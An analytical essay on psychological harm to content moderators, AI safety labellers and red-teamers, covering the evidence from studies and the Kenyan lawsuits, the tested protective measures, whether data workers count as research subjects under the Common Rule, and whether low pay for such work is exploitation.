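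Trained evaluators gave diagnostic interviews to the 45 people in the American sample. Some were moderators, and the others were data labellers and technical support workers who did not expect to process large amounts of graphic content. The interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as 1.5 standard deviations more severe, which is a very large difference. The moderators were also about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but this ratio is imprecise because it seems to rest on only seven cases. The published percentages fit six of 19 moderators and one of 26 comparison workers.

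Even so, this comparison is useful because it makes it harder to blame the moderators' symptoms on technology work in general. It also suggests that labelling is not harmful in itself. Drawing boxes around pedestrians is psychologically different from classifying descriptions of rape. However, the comparison can't rule out that people who take moderation jobs already differ from those who take the other jobs.

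Gauthier and colleagues concluded that the amount of exposure alone does not explain who becomes ill. Negative thoughts, continuing stress and a habit of avoiding problems all predicted more severe PTSD and depression, including three months later. The link between negative thoughts and depression is to be expected, because frequent thoughts such as "I am a failure" are close to being a symptom of depression. It is more useful to employers to know that moderators who rated their workplace culture poorly were more depressed, though depression could also lower the rating.

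### The Kenyan diagnoses

In December 2024, lawyers for former Facebook moderators filed medical reports with the employment court in Nairobi. The moderators had worked for Sama and were suing both Sama and Meta. Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had assessed 144 volunteers from among the 185 claimants. He classed 81% of them, about 117 people, as having severe PTSD, though some headlines reported more than 140.

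This rate is far higher than the one in four with probable PTSD among the contractors' moderators in the Gauthier study. Even if none of the other 41 claimants had severe PTSD, the rate among all 185 would be 63%. The Nairobi moderators may well have seen worse material. But they had also decided to sue, and those who felt most harmed had the most reason to join the case and volunteer for an assessment. Everyone involved also knew that the results would be used in court.

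The assessments also took place after Sama closed its moderation operation, when many claimants had long been without steady work. Unemployment alone can cause depression and anxiety. Some of the moderators came from countries at war and may already have been traumatized when they started the job. Without a comparison group, such as former Sama staff who had labelled street scenes and lost their jobs at the same time, nobody can say how much of the illness the content caused.

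Even so, the psychiatrists' reports are good evidence that many of the claimants are seriously ill. A psychiatrist who examines a patient can ask about other causes, which isn't possible with a ten-question form, and the defendants can challenge the psychiatrist's findings. The reports are weak evidence, however, of how common such illness is among moderators in general.

### From video to text

The labellers on Sama's OpenAI contracts read text, whereas most of the evidence above comes from people who saw at least some images and video. The evidence about these labellers comes from interviews. All four workers who spoke to Perrigo said the job had scarred them mentally. One described recurring visions after reading a passage about a man abusing an animal in front of a child. Mophat Okinyi, who checked the labels on sexual content, told the *Guardian* in 2023 that he had become suspicious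 of the people around him and that his wife had left him because he had changed.

These accounts show that text can leave lasting mental images, but not how often it does. Text may be milder than video. Moderators in interviews said they turned off the sound or shrank the picture to make a video more bearable, which suggests that sensory detail adds to the distress. But labellers can't skim, because a long story may become abusive only near the end. Sama's labellers also had roughly two minutes or more for each passage, whereas Spence and DeMarco cite estimates that a moderator decides in 10 to 30 seconds.

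*The role of decision making in the negative impact of content moderation* (2026) describes three experiments in which having to judge disturbing images did not make them more harmful than only looking at them. In the third experiment, people who only watched had a larger increase in negative mood than those who made decisions. If judging adds little harm, the findings on moderators should apply reasonably well to labellers who see similar material, but less well to those who only read text.

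### Why red-teaming may harm differently

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes how red-teamers take on the character of someone such as a sex trafficker or a racist, invent a plan that this person might use against the model, and then judge how harmful the result is. If the model refuses, they have to think of a better approach. One red-teamer quoted in the paper said, "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Some workers prepare by studying real extremist groups to learn how they talk.

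Red-teaming could cause what psychologists call moral injury, the guilt and shame that follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. A red-teamer who gets a model to write a racist threat has asked for it, and perhaps spent an hour finding the words that would produce it, whereas a moderator who sees such a threat can at least blame its author.

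Pendse and colleagues support this argument mainly by analogy. American veterans who had killed in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers adjusted for exposure to violence. Slaughterhouse workers also have high rates of depression and intrusive thoughts. Some actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees began to notice similar symptoms in themselves. In a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people who gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman showed physical signs of stress, although they knew she was not real. The reaction was weaker but still measurable when people communicated with her only by text.

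The analogies with killing are weak because a red-teamer hurts nobody. The Milgram experiment is much closer to red-teaming, but a racing heart in a laboratory isn't evidence of lasting illness. The acting examples closely resemble the role-play in red-teaming, but they are individual cases and don't show how common the problem is.

Alice Qian Zhang and colleagues gathered more direct evidence by interviewing red-teamers, moderators and data labellers. According to Pendse and colleagues, the red-teamers described moral injury, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness, and felt worse about themselves the better they were at the job. Gillespie and colleagues cite the same interviews to show that all three groups faced similar psychological challenges. Some of the same researchers worked on the interviews and both articles, so the articles are not independent confirmation. Gillespie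 and colleagues also say there is little empirical research on the psychological effects of red-teaming.

Anthropic reported a more positive experience in a 2022 study. It recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and told them to make a chatbot behave badly. In questionnaires about how the work made them feel, they generally reported enjoying it and did not report strong negative emotions.

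Both results may be correct. Anthropic had consulted content-safety professionals on how to protect the workers, who received warnings and could choose topics they felt able to handle. Mechanical Turk also lets people drop a job they dislike, so those who did the most red-teaming were probably those who minded it least. An outsourced worker with a quota, an assigned topic and no other income has less freedom to avoid distressing work. Scale AI says it allows workers to stop a task, but this is a real choice only if other paid tasks are available.

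Enjoyment measured around the time of a task is also weak evidence about sleep or self-image six months later. Low demand for help does not reliably show that people are well. Organisers of a red-teaming event at the hacker conference DEF CON pointed out that nobody had used the therapists on call, but Gillespie and colleagues object that stigma and other barriers can keep people from seeking support they need.

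Researchers may need different instruments to measure harm to red-teamers. The DSM-5 criteria for PTSD refer to the details of traumatic events, but a murder invented by a chatbot is fictional. A red-teamer with nightmares and persistent guilt might therefore not qualify for a PTSD diagnosis, so a study that counted only PTSD could miss the harm that Zhang's interviewees described.

### Exposure limits and rotation

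The simplest protection is to limit how much harmful content workers see. In *Tech Workers Rising*, UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, calls for strict time limits on such content and no productivity targets for the worst of it. The evidence for limits comes mostly from surveys. At the entertainment company, moderators with daily exposure averaged 16.9 on the distress scale, compared with 12.7 for those with weekly or monthly exposure and 12.3 for those with less. The large gap is between daily and less frequent exposure, which suggests that a few days a week without such material could help. But moderators reported their own exposure, and those who were already distressed may have found more of the content distressing and so reported more exposure.

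Rotation spreads the same material across more people. Suppose one worker in a team of five handles all the disturbing content and the other four rarely see any. If the survey averages reflected cause and effect, the team's average distress score would be about 13.2, compared with about 12.7 if all five took one day each. The worker who previously did it all would benefit, while the other four would be slightly worse off. That may be fairer, but it would hardly reduce total distress. Spence and DeMarco recommend rotation and mandatory breaks as measures shown to work, but they cite journalism rather than a trial.

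### Blurring, greyscale and imagined glass

Facebook lets moderators blur images or turn them grey. Studies of whether this reduces distress have had mixed results, though the idea is plausible because colour and detail make an image more upsetting. *No Evidence of Protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work from the same research group in which neither tool helped. In one experiment, 309 people recruited online judged 32 images, most of them disturbing, and were randomly assigned to see them blurred, in greyscale or unaltered. Anxiety rose and mood fell by similar amounts in all three groups, and intrusive memories were about equally frequent.

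In a second experiment, participants could choose the format. 70% kept the original images, and half of them mentioned wanting to judge accurately. Moderators and labellers whose bonuses depend on accuracy have an even stronger reason not to blur images.

Other designs have done better. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) had working moderators view normal images for two weeks and altered ones for the next two. Greyscale improved positive feelings and blurring reduced them, but neither changed negative feelings. The moderators knew what was being tested, which could explain the improvement. In separate online experiments, blurring reduced the emotional impact without reducing accuracy when workers could uncover parts of an image themselves, so control may matter more than the blur. These methods don't help with text, because labellers have to read the words to classify them.

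Guides for journalists recommend a mental version of the same protection, in which viewers imagine bulletproof glass in front of the screen. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers could adopt it. McDonough and colleagues tested it on 202 people, who judged 32 images either with or without the instruction to imagine the glass. Anxiety rose in both groups from about 9 to about 14 on a scale from 6 to 24. During five minutes of reading afterwards, people who had imagined the glass had an average of 9.4 intrusive memories, compared with 9.9 for the others. Their memories were less vivid and less unwanted, but not significantly less distressing. The researchers concluded that nobody should recommend the technique to moderators.

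The participants' opinions were a poor guide to whether the technique worked. Anxiety rose more among the 40 people who thought the imagined glass had helped them than among the 60 who did not. Perhaps the most sensitive people were also the most eager to believe the technique worked. Employers should therefore not treat workers' approval of a protective tool as proof that it protects them.

These experiments also strengthen the case that the material itself causes harm. They compared participants with their own baseline, and 32 images were enough to make them more anxious. But the effect was immediate and the exposure short, so the experiments can't show what happens to someone who does the work for a year.

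### Counselling and colleagues

Counselling is the protection employers mention most readily, but its measured benefits are modest. At the entertainment company, moderators who used the wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma than those who did not, but no less general distress. An earlier survey, *Content moderator coping strategies*, found no link between using such services and either kind of symptom. Both results could understate the benefit, because people who feel worse are more likely to seek help. A trial could avoid this problem by offering counselling to a randomly chosen group of workers first and to the rest a few months later.

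McDonough and colleagues describe two other programmes with discouraging results. During a three-month resilience course for moderators, burnout and secondary trauma stayed level and resilience fell slightly. The stable scores could mean the course kept them from getting worse or had no effect. In the other study, showing experienced moderators pictures of baby animals during breaks increased their stress.

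Workers often say they can't use the support that exists on paper. Perrigo's interviewees were entitled to sessions with "wellness" counsellors but said these were unhelpful, and rare because of the pressure to be productive. Two said they were offered only group sessions. Sama replied that individual sessions were available too, and that its therapists were licensed and accessible at any time. In a Thomson Reuters Foundation report carried by BusinessWorld, a moderator named Tunc said that if she took a wellness break, her team leader would ask where she was and tell her the queue of videos was growing. Meta and the outsourcing firm Telus Digital responded that wellbeing was a top priority and that staff should have healthcare support around the clock.

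Moderators commonly complain about inadequate mental health support. In research described by the University of Queensland (2025), low-paid moderators rarely used such support. Of the 206 moderators surveyed for UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, 80.7% said that their employer needed to do more for their mental health. A union's survey is likely to attract dissatisfied workers. However, employers' figures on the counselling they offer would not show whether workers can use it, since a firm can offer unlimited counselling and still set targets that leave no time for it.

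Some moderators are also reluctant to use counselling because they fear that the counsellor will report them to their employer, and others because they worry about traumatising the counsellor. At the entertainment company, 31% had at least some concern about confidentiality, and they were more distressed than those who had none. A counsellor who is independent of the outsourcing firm might help, especially where contracts are short and workers have reason to hide any sign of weakness.

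Support from colleagues has a more consistent record. It was associated with lower distress in both of Spence's 2024 surveys. *Content Moderators' Strategies for Coping with the Stress of Moderating Content Online*, by Spence, Harrison and colleagues, reports that the 11 moderators interviewed, who all dealt with child sexual abuse material, stressed its importance. The evidence is correlational, but this support is inexpensive to provide. Outsourcing often removes it, because people who work from home through a platform may never meet a colleague, and confidentiality agreements can make workers afraid to discuss what they have seen, even with those who have seen the same things.

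### Stepping out of a role

Pendse and colleagues propose that red-teamers borrow de-roling, a practice from the theatre. After a performance, actors do something to mark the end of the part, such as moving to another room, and talk with others about how playing it felt. A red-teamer could use a separate computer profile and a different name for the attacks, log out at the end of a session, and then discuss it with other red-teamers. The aim is to keep the thoughts of the attacker they play separate from their own.

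De-roling addresses moral injury better than blurring or a general wellness session would. But Pendse and colleagues propose it based on actors' experience and do not test it on red-teamers. The imagined glass, a technique that came from journalism with similar credentials, failed, which is a reason to test de-roling before relying on it. De-roling also takes time at the end of each session. Pendse and colleagues suggest that a professional body could bargain for a guaranteed minimum, as actors' unions do on safety. Without one, red-teamers on platforms that pay by the task would have to de-role unpaid.

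## Whether data workers count as research participants

In the United States, a person who counts as a human subject gains protections that few data workers have. An ethics committee (an institutional review board, or IRB) normally has to approve a study before it starts. The researchers must explain the risks, and participants can leave at any time without penalty. If safety labellers and red-teamers were human subjects, a client lab would have to arrange these protections before sending them any material.

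### The Common Rule

These protections come from the Common Rule, a regulation that many US federal agencies share and that other countries have used as a model. According to the US health department's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), it applies to research that those agencies conduct, support or otherwise regulate, including research abroad. Nearly all American universities also follow it for studies without government funding. A company that pays for its own data work does not have to follow it unless it has agreed to. OpenAI's contracts with Sama were private and commercial, so the Common Rule almost certainly did not cover the labellers in Nairobi, whatever their tasks were.

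The definitions still matter, because universities hire data workers too and writers on AI ethics use the same definitions to argue about who deserves protection. The first requirement is that the activity be research, meaning a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Fair Pay*, take this to exclude industry research. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, disagrees, although he works for Google DeepMind. He points out that AI companies often claim broader aims than improving a product, such as making AI safe for humanity. Some of their work, such as OpenAI's published paper on its content filter, does produce general knowledge.

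The second requirement is harder for data workers to meet. A human subject is "a living individual about whom" a researcher obtains information by interacting with them, and then uses, studies or analyses it. Someone also counts if a researcher obtains or uses identifiable private information about them. OHRP's *What Is Human Subjects Research?*, a training guide from the office that enforces the rule for the health department, illustrates "about whom" with a study of newborns. The babies are the subjects if researchers ask mothers only for facts about their babies, but the mothers are the subjects if researchers ask what they think of their babies' behaviour.

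### Four kinds of data work

When a university team pays people to mark passages as hateful or harmless and trains a filter on the results, the information it collects is about the passages. On the usual reading, the labellers are therefore not human subjects, however disturbing the passages may be. Shmueli and colleagues see two complications. First, a person's view of what counts as hate speech can indicate their politics. Second, Amazon's Mechanical Turk gives researchers a permanent ID for each worker that can be traced to a name and a bank account, and they regard that ID as identifiable private information. The second point may not help offshore workers much, because the outsourcing firm holds their names and the client lab may receive only the labels.

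Workers who rate model answers come closer to being research participants. A rater who says which answer she prefers resembles the mother who says what she thinks of her baby's behaviour. A reward model also predicts what raters will choose, so in a sense it is a model of the raters, even if the lab only wants it to improve a chatbot. But much depends on the instructions. A rater asked "Which answer do you like better?" is reporting her own taste, but safety raters are often asked about the answers themselves, for example "Which answer breaks the policy on weapons?"

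In a third study, researchers record each labeller's age, gender and religion and test whether different groups disagree about which passages are hateful. These labellers are clearly human subjects, because the analysis is about them. Yet they may be reading the same passages as the labellers in the first study, with the same risk of nightmares.

Red-teaming alone mostly yields information about the chatbot, but red-teamers become human subjects if researchers also survey them about their mood and sleep and analyse the answers. Anthropic did this with its questionnaires in 2022, though the rule would not normally bind it because it is a private company. A review board would presumably examine the attacks as well as the survey, because OHRP counts asking people to complete a task for research purposes as an intervention. But if a company would have run the attacks anyway and outside researchers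 only added the survey, the board might review only the survey. This discourages researchers from measuring the harm, because a team that exposes people to the same material without asking how they are may not need approval.

Whether data workers count as research participants depends on whom the researchers are learning about, but the danger to safety labellers and red-teamers comes mainly from what they read and write. Most of the disagreement over how to classify them comes from this mismatch.

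### Labellers as members of the research team

Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023) give the most careful defence of the narrow reading in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*. They found that university boards interpret the same definition of human subjects research in opposite ways. Loyola University's board includes almost any published work that involves interaction with people. Whittier College's board says that interviews about things, products or policies may fall outside the definition.

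In some studies, data workers are clearly human subjects. In one experiment, Kaushik and other colleagues paid two groups of crowdworkers 15 cents for each question they wrote about a passage, and paid one group another 15 cents for every question that fooled an AI model. The researchers then compared the two groups' questions to learn how the set-up had changed the workers' behaviour. These workers were human subjects because both the data and the analysis were about them.

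For ordinary labelling, by contrast, Kaushik and colleagues argue that the classification should be the same whoever does the work. Researchers with small datasets often label the data themselves. For example, one team hired crowdworkers to highlight the evidence for each label in a text, while another team did its own highlighting. Because the task was the same, the crowdworkers and the researchers who did it should be considered either all human subjects or all part of the research team.

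Kaushik and colleagues give three reasons for the second answer. First, a researcher who labels her own data does not seem to be experimenting on herself. Second, her labels come from her but are not about her, and the research uses them to build a tool, not as evidence to analyse. Third, members of a research team constantly give each other information that ends up in a study, so if providing information were enough to make someone a human subject, every member of every team would be one, which Kaushik and colleagues consider absurd.

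The argument is convincing for labels that follow a written policy. It is less convincing for preference data when a lab wants the opinions of a broad range of people, because the lab's own staff could not supply those. It also concerns only how to classify the work. A researcher who labels a hundred violent passages knows why she is doing it, can stop for the day and keeps her salary. A labeller with a quota in Nairobi may have none of these advantages, even if both count as part of the research team.

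### Splitting a study in two

The distinction between "from" and "about" also leaves a loophole, and Kaushik and colleagues describe two versions of it. In the first, one team collects data from crowdworkers and publishes it with anonymous worker codes. A second team then uses the data to study the workers. The first team may not need approval because it learned nothing about the workers, and the second may not need it because it never interacted with them and can't identify them. A single team that did both would need approval.

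Researchers have already used published datasets to study the workers who produced them. Three groups released large language datasets with anonymous worker codes. Geva and colleagues then used them to show that models trained on some workers' writing did poorly on other workers' writing. They also trained models to predict which worker had written a given text. This may not have harmed anyone, but the same could be done with more sensitive data. Kaushik and colleagues mention a project in which crowdworkers provoked a chatbot into unsafe replies and the researchers sorted human remarks by type of offensive language. Someone could use such data to infer which workers were most inclined to use abusive language, or were best at it.

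They propose adding one word to the rule, so that it covers a researcher who obtains information through interaction and "uses, studies, analyzes, *or releases*" it. The first team would then need approval before collecting any data that others could use to study the workers, but later teams would not need it as long as they didn't try to identify anyone.

In the second version of the loophole, a single team files two protocols, one for collecting the data and another for analysing the anonymous records. The team releases no data, so the new word would not cover this version. Kaushik and colleagues therefore suggest that boards review related studies together. They admit this is difficult in machine learning, where researchers often think of their questions after they have the data.

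The government does not seem to have adopted the amendment. Stanford's *Human Subject*, a guidance page with a notice about the 2025 change of administration, still quotes the definition without the extra word. Even if adopted, the amendment would do little for offshore safety labellers, because the rule does not cover a privately funded lab that keeps its labels private, and such a lab releases nothing.

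### The case for wider coverage

Shmueli and colleagues favour broader protection, but they call the question of whether crowdworkers in general are human subjects a "gray area". They warn that covering every crowdworker could have a "chilling effect" on university researchers, who would face paperwork that their competitors in industry avoid. Kaushik and colleagues and the *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), a guide to research on language models, both overstate the paper's position, describing it as treating crowdworkers in general as human subjects.

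Shmueli and colleagues mainly argue that tasks can endanger workers whether or not they fit the definition of research participants. As early as 2000, an organisation that produces language data reported that people annotating broadcast news had nightmares about the work, and it arranged activities to relieve their stress. Shmueli and colleagues argue that labelling violent or hateful text may exceed "minimal risk", the rule's term for harm no greater than people encounter in daily life or routine tests. They note that the rule requires extra safeguards for economically disadvantaged participants, and that many crowdworkers live in countries such as India and Bangladesh. They recommend that researchers weigh every task against the Belmont principles, even when no review board requires it.

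They also point out that research ethics still applies to people who are paid, since universities routinely pay participants, and that a study can need approval even if nobody publishes it. Like Kaushik and colleagues, they are probably too strict in saying that only a board or another institutional official can declare a study exempt from full review. OHRP says the Common Rule does not specify who decides, although most institutions require researchers to submit the study for a decision.

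### How often researchers reported ethics review

For years, AI researchers seldom mentioned whether data workers count as research participants. Shmueli and colleagues found 703 papers from three leading language-technology conferences between 2015 and 2020 that used crowdworkers. Only 14 mentioned approval or exemption by an ethics board, and 122 discussed pay.

In *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023) counted such disclosures at two of the largest AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and compared them with those in two fields with more experience of research on people.

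| Papers using crowdworkers | Years | Mentioned ethics review |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 2018–2022 | 6 of 128 (5%) |
| NeurIPS | 2018–2021 | 15 of 143 (10%) |
| CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction | 2022 | 28 of 66 (42%) |
| Psychology journals from the publisher Springer | 2021 | 193 of 268 (72%) |

A paper that doesn't mention review may still have had it, or may not have needed it. Almost all the psychology papers studied the workers' own behaviour, but only 22 of the 143 NeurIPS papers did. Ten of those 22 mentioned review, compared with five of the other 121. This fits the narrow reading of "about whom", but the definition can't explain everything, and habit seems to matter as well. Seven of the 14 psychology papers that did not study behaviour still reported a review, while none of the nine behavioural papers at ICLR from 2018 to 2021 did.

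Conferences can change what researchers disclose by asking them about it. In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist with questions about pay and ethics review. The share of crowdsourcing papers that disclosed pay rose from 12% to 54% in a year, but the share that mentioned ethics review rose only from 18% to 19%.

McKee later used a language model to search 9,556 papers and found 838 that had collected new data from people. Among these, 53.6% of the NeurIPS papers from 2021 and 2022 reported ethics review, compared with 9.9% of the papers from 2021 to 2023 at AAAI, another large AI conference. The NeurIPS figure is much higher than Hawkins and Mittelstadt's, but the two counts don't establish a trend because McKee's search included user studies and volunteers that their keywords could miss.

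Current conference rules mostly don't settle who counts as a human subject. NeurIPS (2026) tells researchers whose work involves direct interaction with people to follow their institution's review process, or to arrange an informal equivalent if there is none. ICML, another major conference, adapts the NeurIPS code in its *Research Ethics*. ICLR names annotators as an example of human subjects and says researchers should assess and report whether approval is needed. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main language-technology conferences, lists annotators separately from research participants. It asks the same questions about both groups, on risks, pay, consent and review, and accepts a "no" if researchers give a reason.

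The rules on pay differ even within one conference. The NeurIPS handbook requires the minimum hourly rate in the region where the work is done. The conference's checklist, which *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reproduces, refers to the minimum wage "in the country of the data collector", which could mean the researcher's country. These rules apply only to people who submit papers, so a client lab that buys a million safety labels but publishes nothing does not have to follow them.

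### Why the analogy with research is attractive

The Common Rule leaves out most offshore data workers, but the moral reasons behind it could still apply to them. Any regulation has to draw a line somewhere, and workers who fall just outside it may face the same dangers as the people the regulation protects.

Safety labellers and red-teamers accept a psychological risk so that strangers can use a chatbot safely, much as trial participants accept a medical risk for future patients. Many of these workers are poor enough to find the work hard to refuse. The client lab knows far more than they do about the material, and some workers don't know who the client is. The client is usually a foreign company, which can move the work elsewhere if one country becomes too demanding.

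The closest comparison is with healthy volunteers in early drug trials. They expect no medical benefit and often take part for the money, some of them repeatedly as a source of income. Research rules still entitle them to a warning, an independent review and a right to stop. Pay therefore seems a poor reason to deny labellers the same protections.

Ethics review also happens before anyone is exposed to harmful content. The former Facebook moderators in Nairobi had psychiatric assessments only after they lost their jobs and went to court. A review board could have examined the material and the daily targets and demanded changes before the moderators started work.

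### Why data work is still a job

However, these features are common in ordinary work. Ambulance crews see terrible things for other people's benefit, and garment workers in poor countries sew for foreign brands that know more about the factory's risks than the workers do. People don't generally consider either group research participants. These workers need decent wages, limited hours, sick pay, compensation for injury and the right to bargain together. Labour law, unlike ethics boards, is designed to provide these things.

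Ethics boards would also not be well suited to protecting someone who labels violent text for years. They usually approve one study at a time, but a labeller may work on projects for several clients, and the harm may build up across them. The right to leave is valuable to participants partly because they aren't supposed to depend on a study for a living, but a labeller who leaves may be unable to pay the rent. Boards also worry that high payments might tempt people into danger, which is a poor fit for an industry where workers mostly complain of low pay.

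Another difference is that patients in trials often believe their doctors chose each procedure for the patient's benefit, when the study design requires it. This mistake is called the *therapeutic misconception*, and much of research ethics aims to prevent or correct it. Data workers don't make it, because they know they are working for someone else's benefit.

This last objection is weaker than it looks. Research rules cover healthy volunteers, even though they have no illness to treat. Data workers can also be badly mistaken about what they have agreed to, as was the moderator Teleperformance hired as a customer service representative.

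Labour law offers a much stronger argument for protecting data workers than research ethics does. Kaushik and colleagues also conclude that crowdworkers who are not human subjects should be protected by employment and workplace safety rules. But data workers often lack the protection they need. Many are contractors on paper, and in Kenya no minimum wage legally covers data work. Some may therefore have no protection from either labour law or research ethics.

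It makes more sense to treat data workers as workers than as research participants, and to borrow from research ethics the protections whose reasons also apply to them. Rules that exist because patients confuse research with treatment need not apply. An employment contract could sensibly include a full warning, a right to refuse particular material without losing pay, and an independent check before the work begins. An outsourcing firm could arrange this check for each new labelling project, much as Anthropic consulted content-safety professionals in 2022. The reviewers would need to see real samples of the material and have the power to lower the quota.

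## Whether low pay that workers accept is exploitation

Treating data workers as workers doesn't settle how much they should be paid. Most of the labellers on Sama's OpenAI contracts took home less than $1.50 an hour, yet they had accepted the job and, according to one worker, did not want to lose it. If a worker prefers a job to her other options, it isn't obvious that the company offering it has wronged her.

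Philosophers have debated this problem mostly using the examples of garment factories and drug trials. Among writers on data work, the political theorist James Muldoon comes closest to a theory of exploitation. *Feeding the Machine* (2024), which he wrote with Mark Graham and Callum Cant, describes AI as an "extraction machine" that draws labour and other resources from poorer regions. But this criticism applies to the whole industry and does not establish what wage would be fair.

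### Reservation prices and the surplus

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer gave the most influential account of exploitation that benefits both sides in his book *Exploitation* (1996). He argues that someone can gain from a deal and still be treated unfairly, because they gain less than they should have. *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (Zwolinski, 2007) retells one of his examples, a court case about a ship in distress. The master of a nearby tug offered a rope for £1,000, and the ship's master agreed. The ship was far better off than if the tug had left, but a court later ordered the return of £800 because the bargain was so unreasonable.

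To compare gains, economists use reservation prices. A worker's reservation price, *r*, is the lowest wage she would accept before turning the job down. An employer's, *v*, is the most it would pay before doing without her. Any wage *w* between the two leaves both better off, and the distance between them is the surplus:

surplus = v − r = (w − r) + (v − w)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of an employer to whom each hour of work is worth $10 and a worker who would accept any wage above $2. At a wage of $3, the worker gets $1 of the $8 surplus and the employer gets $7.

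Splitting the surplus equally seems to be the wrong test of a fair wage, because it gives a lower wage to a more desperate worker. A well-known solution to bargaining problems, due to the mathematician John Nash, picks the wage w that maximizes (w − r)(v − w), where r is the lowest wage the worker would accept and v is the most the employer would pay. If each dollar is worth the same to both sides, that wage is (v + r)/2, which splits the surplus equally. With r = $2 and v = $10, it is $6. If the worker's other options get worse, so that she would accept $1, it falls to $5.50.

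Equal division also gives odd results elsewhere. A hiker dying of thirst pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If he values his life at $1 million, he receives 99.9% of the surplus, so by this standard he is exploiting the seller.

Wertheimer instead asked what the price would be in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side takes special advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. With several tugs competing for the job, the rope would have cost much less than £1,000. He accepted that a competitive price might still be unjust for other reasons.

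By this standard, a client lab would have to make sure workers know what the material is before they accept the job. It would also have to pay what informed workers with other offers would demand. It might not have to pay a living wage, because even a competitive wage can be very low where many people compete for few jobs.

The available figures suggest data work may fail even this fairly lenient test. In a competitive market with good information, employers usually have to pay more for unpleasant work than for pleasant work that needs the same skills. But the December 2025 survey of Kenyan data workers found no consistent premium for daily exposure to graphic content. An oversupply of applicants could also explain this, but workers can't ask for extra pay for reading descriptions of rape if the job is advertised as customer service.

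Critics reply that unequal information and pressure don't always make a price unfair. Someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich, and the seller does nothing wrong. But it matters why workers are uninformed, and where job descriptions were misleading, the employer was the cause.

### What doubling the labellers' pay would have cost

OpenAI's contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000, allow a rough estimate of what better pay would have cost OpenAI. At $12.50 an hour, that sum buys 16,000 hours of work. The highest take-home pay for an ordinary labeller was $1.44 an hour.

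| | Actual pay | Double pay |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller's take-home pay per hour | $1.44 | $2.88 |
| Total for 16,000 hours | $23,040 | $46,080 |
| Price to OpenAI per hour | $12.50 | $13.94 |
| Price of the contracts | $200,000 | $223,040 |

Doubling the labellers' pay would have added about 12% to the price of the contracts. That percentage doesn't depend on the contracts' total value, so it also holds for the $150,000 figure OpenAI later gave.

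The calculation assumes that Sama paid labellers for one hour for each hour it billed. If it paid them for two, because of training or gaps between batches, the price would rise by 23%. The calculation also ignores taxes. If tax and other deductions made the raise cost 50% more, the price would rise by about 17%. In either case, the labellers' pay was still a small part of what OpenAI paid.

Sama said the $12.50 hourly rate covered all its costs, so the difference between that rate and the labellers' pay was not necessarily profit. Suppose its profit was 10% of the rate, or $1.25 an hour. Doubling the labellers' pay without charging OpenAI more would have cost Sama another $1.44 an hour, turning that profit into a loss of 19 cents. If Sama's reply is accurate, the question is mainly whether OpenAI, which could have paid more, treated the labellers fairly.

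Outsiders can't calculate how the surplus was divided because they don't know the most OpenAI would have paid, but the cost of hiring Americans gives a rough idea. The median American data worker in the Communications Workers of America survey earned $15 an hour. Adding the $11 or so that Sama charged on top of take-home pay makes about $26, and American overheads are probably higher. OpenAI was saving perhaps half the price by hiring in Kenya, and a raise of $1.44 would have used up about a tenth of that saving.

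The lowest wage that workers would accept is just as uncertain. If they didn't foresee how the harmful content would affect them, the wage they were willing to accept at the start was too low to account for the harm the job did to them.

### The non-worseness claim

However cheap a raise would have been, OpenAI was free not to hire anyone in Kenya. The strongest defence of low pay starts from that freedom. Applied to safety labelling, it goes as follows:

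1. A client lab does nothing wrong if it buys no labels from Kenya.
2. A Kenyan who takes a labelling job is better off than she would be without the offer.
3. She consents to the terms.
4. The deal harms nobody else.
5. A deal that meets these conditions can't be morally worse than no deal.
6. So hiring her at a low wage is no worse than not hiring her.
7. Since not hiring her is permissible, hiring her at a low wage is permissible too.

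Step 5 is the non-worseness claim. Wertheimer named it but doubted it, as most writers on exploitation do. Malmqvist (2016), in *Better to Exploit than to Neglect?*, describes the same puzzle in medical research. Sponsors have no duty to run trials in poor countries, even where people would benefit greatly. If they do run trials there, however, research ethics forbids them to exploit participants who would consent to it and gain from it.

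Zwolinski uses the claim to defend sweatshop wages. In 1996 workers at a Nike plant in Serang, Indonesia, earned 5,200 rupiahs a day, while a typical farm worker earned 2,000. Few people blamed Nike for doing nothing for the farm workers, so Zwolinski finds it odd to blame the company for doing something for the factory workers, even if it didn't do enough. An American firm that manufactures at home does nothing for either group and attracts much less criticism.

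To resist this, Zwolinski says, critics need an "interaction principle", which holds that dealing with people for mutual benefit gives you duties to them that you would not otherwise have. He considers two defences of it. The first is that an employer may be better placed than a stranger to help its workers, but extra money helps almost anyone, and a stranger can send it too. The second, from the philosopher Ruth Sample, is that exploitation degrades people in a way that neglect does not. He answers that the people we neglect are just as valuable as those we hire, so it's hard to see why ignoring them completely should be the lesser wrong.

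He still thinks that sweatshops can wrongfully exploit workers in other ways, through physical or psychological abuse that violates their rights. He cites a pregnant worker whose employer threatened to dismiss her if she sought medical help, and who kept quiet even when she began to haemorrhage. A supervisor who punished a labeller for seeing a counsellor would probably commit the same kind of wrong, even if the pay were good.

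Zwolinski also relies on evidence that sweatshops pay well by local standards. He cites research by Powell and Skarbek that found sweatshop wages were three to seven times the national income in four countries, including Haiti and Honduras. By contrast, most Kenyan data workers who responded to the December 2025 survey earned well below the national average. The work may still have been their best option, since many would otherwise have had no job, but the benefit is smaller than the one Zwolinski had in mind.

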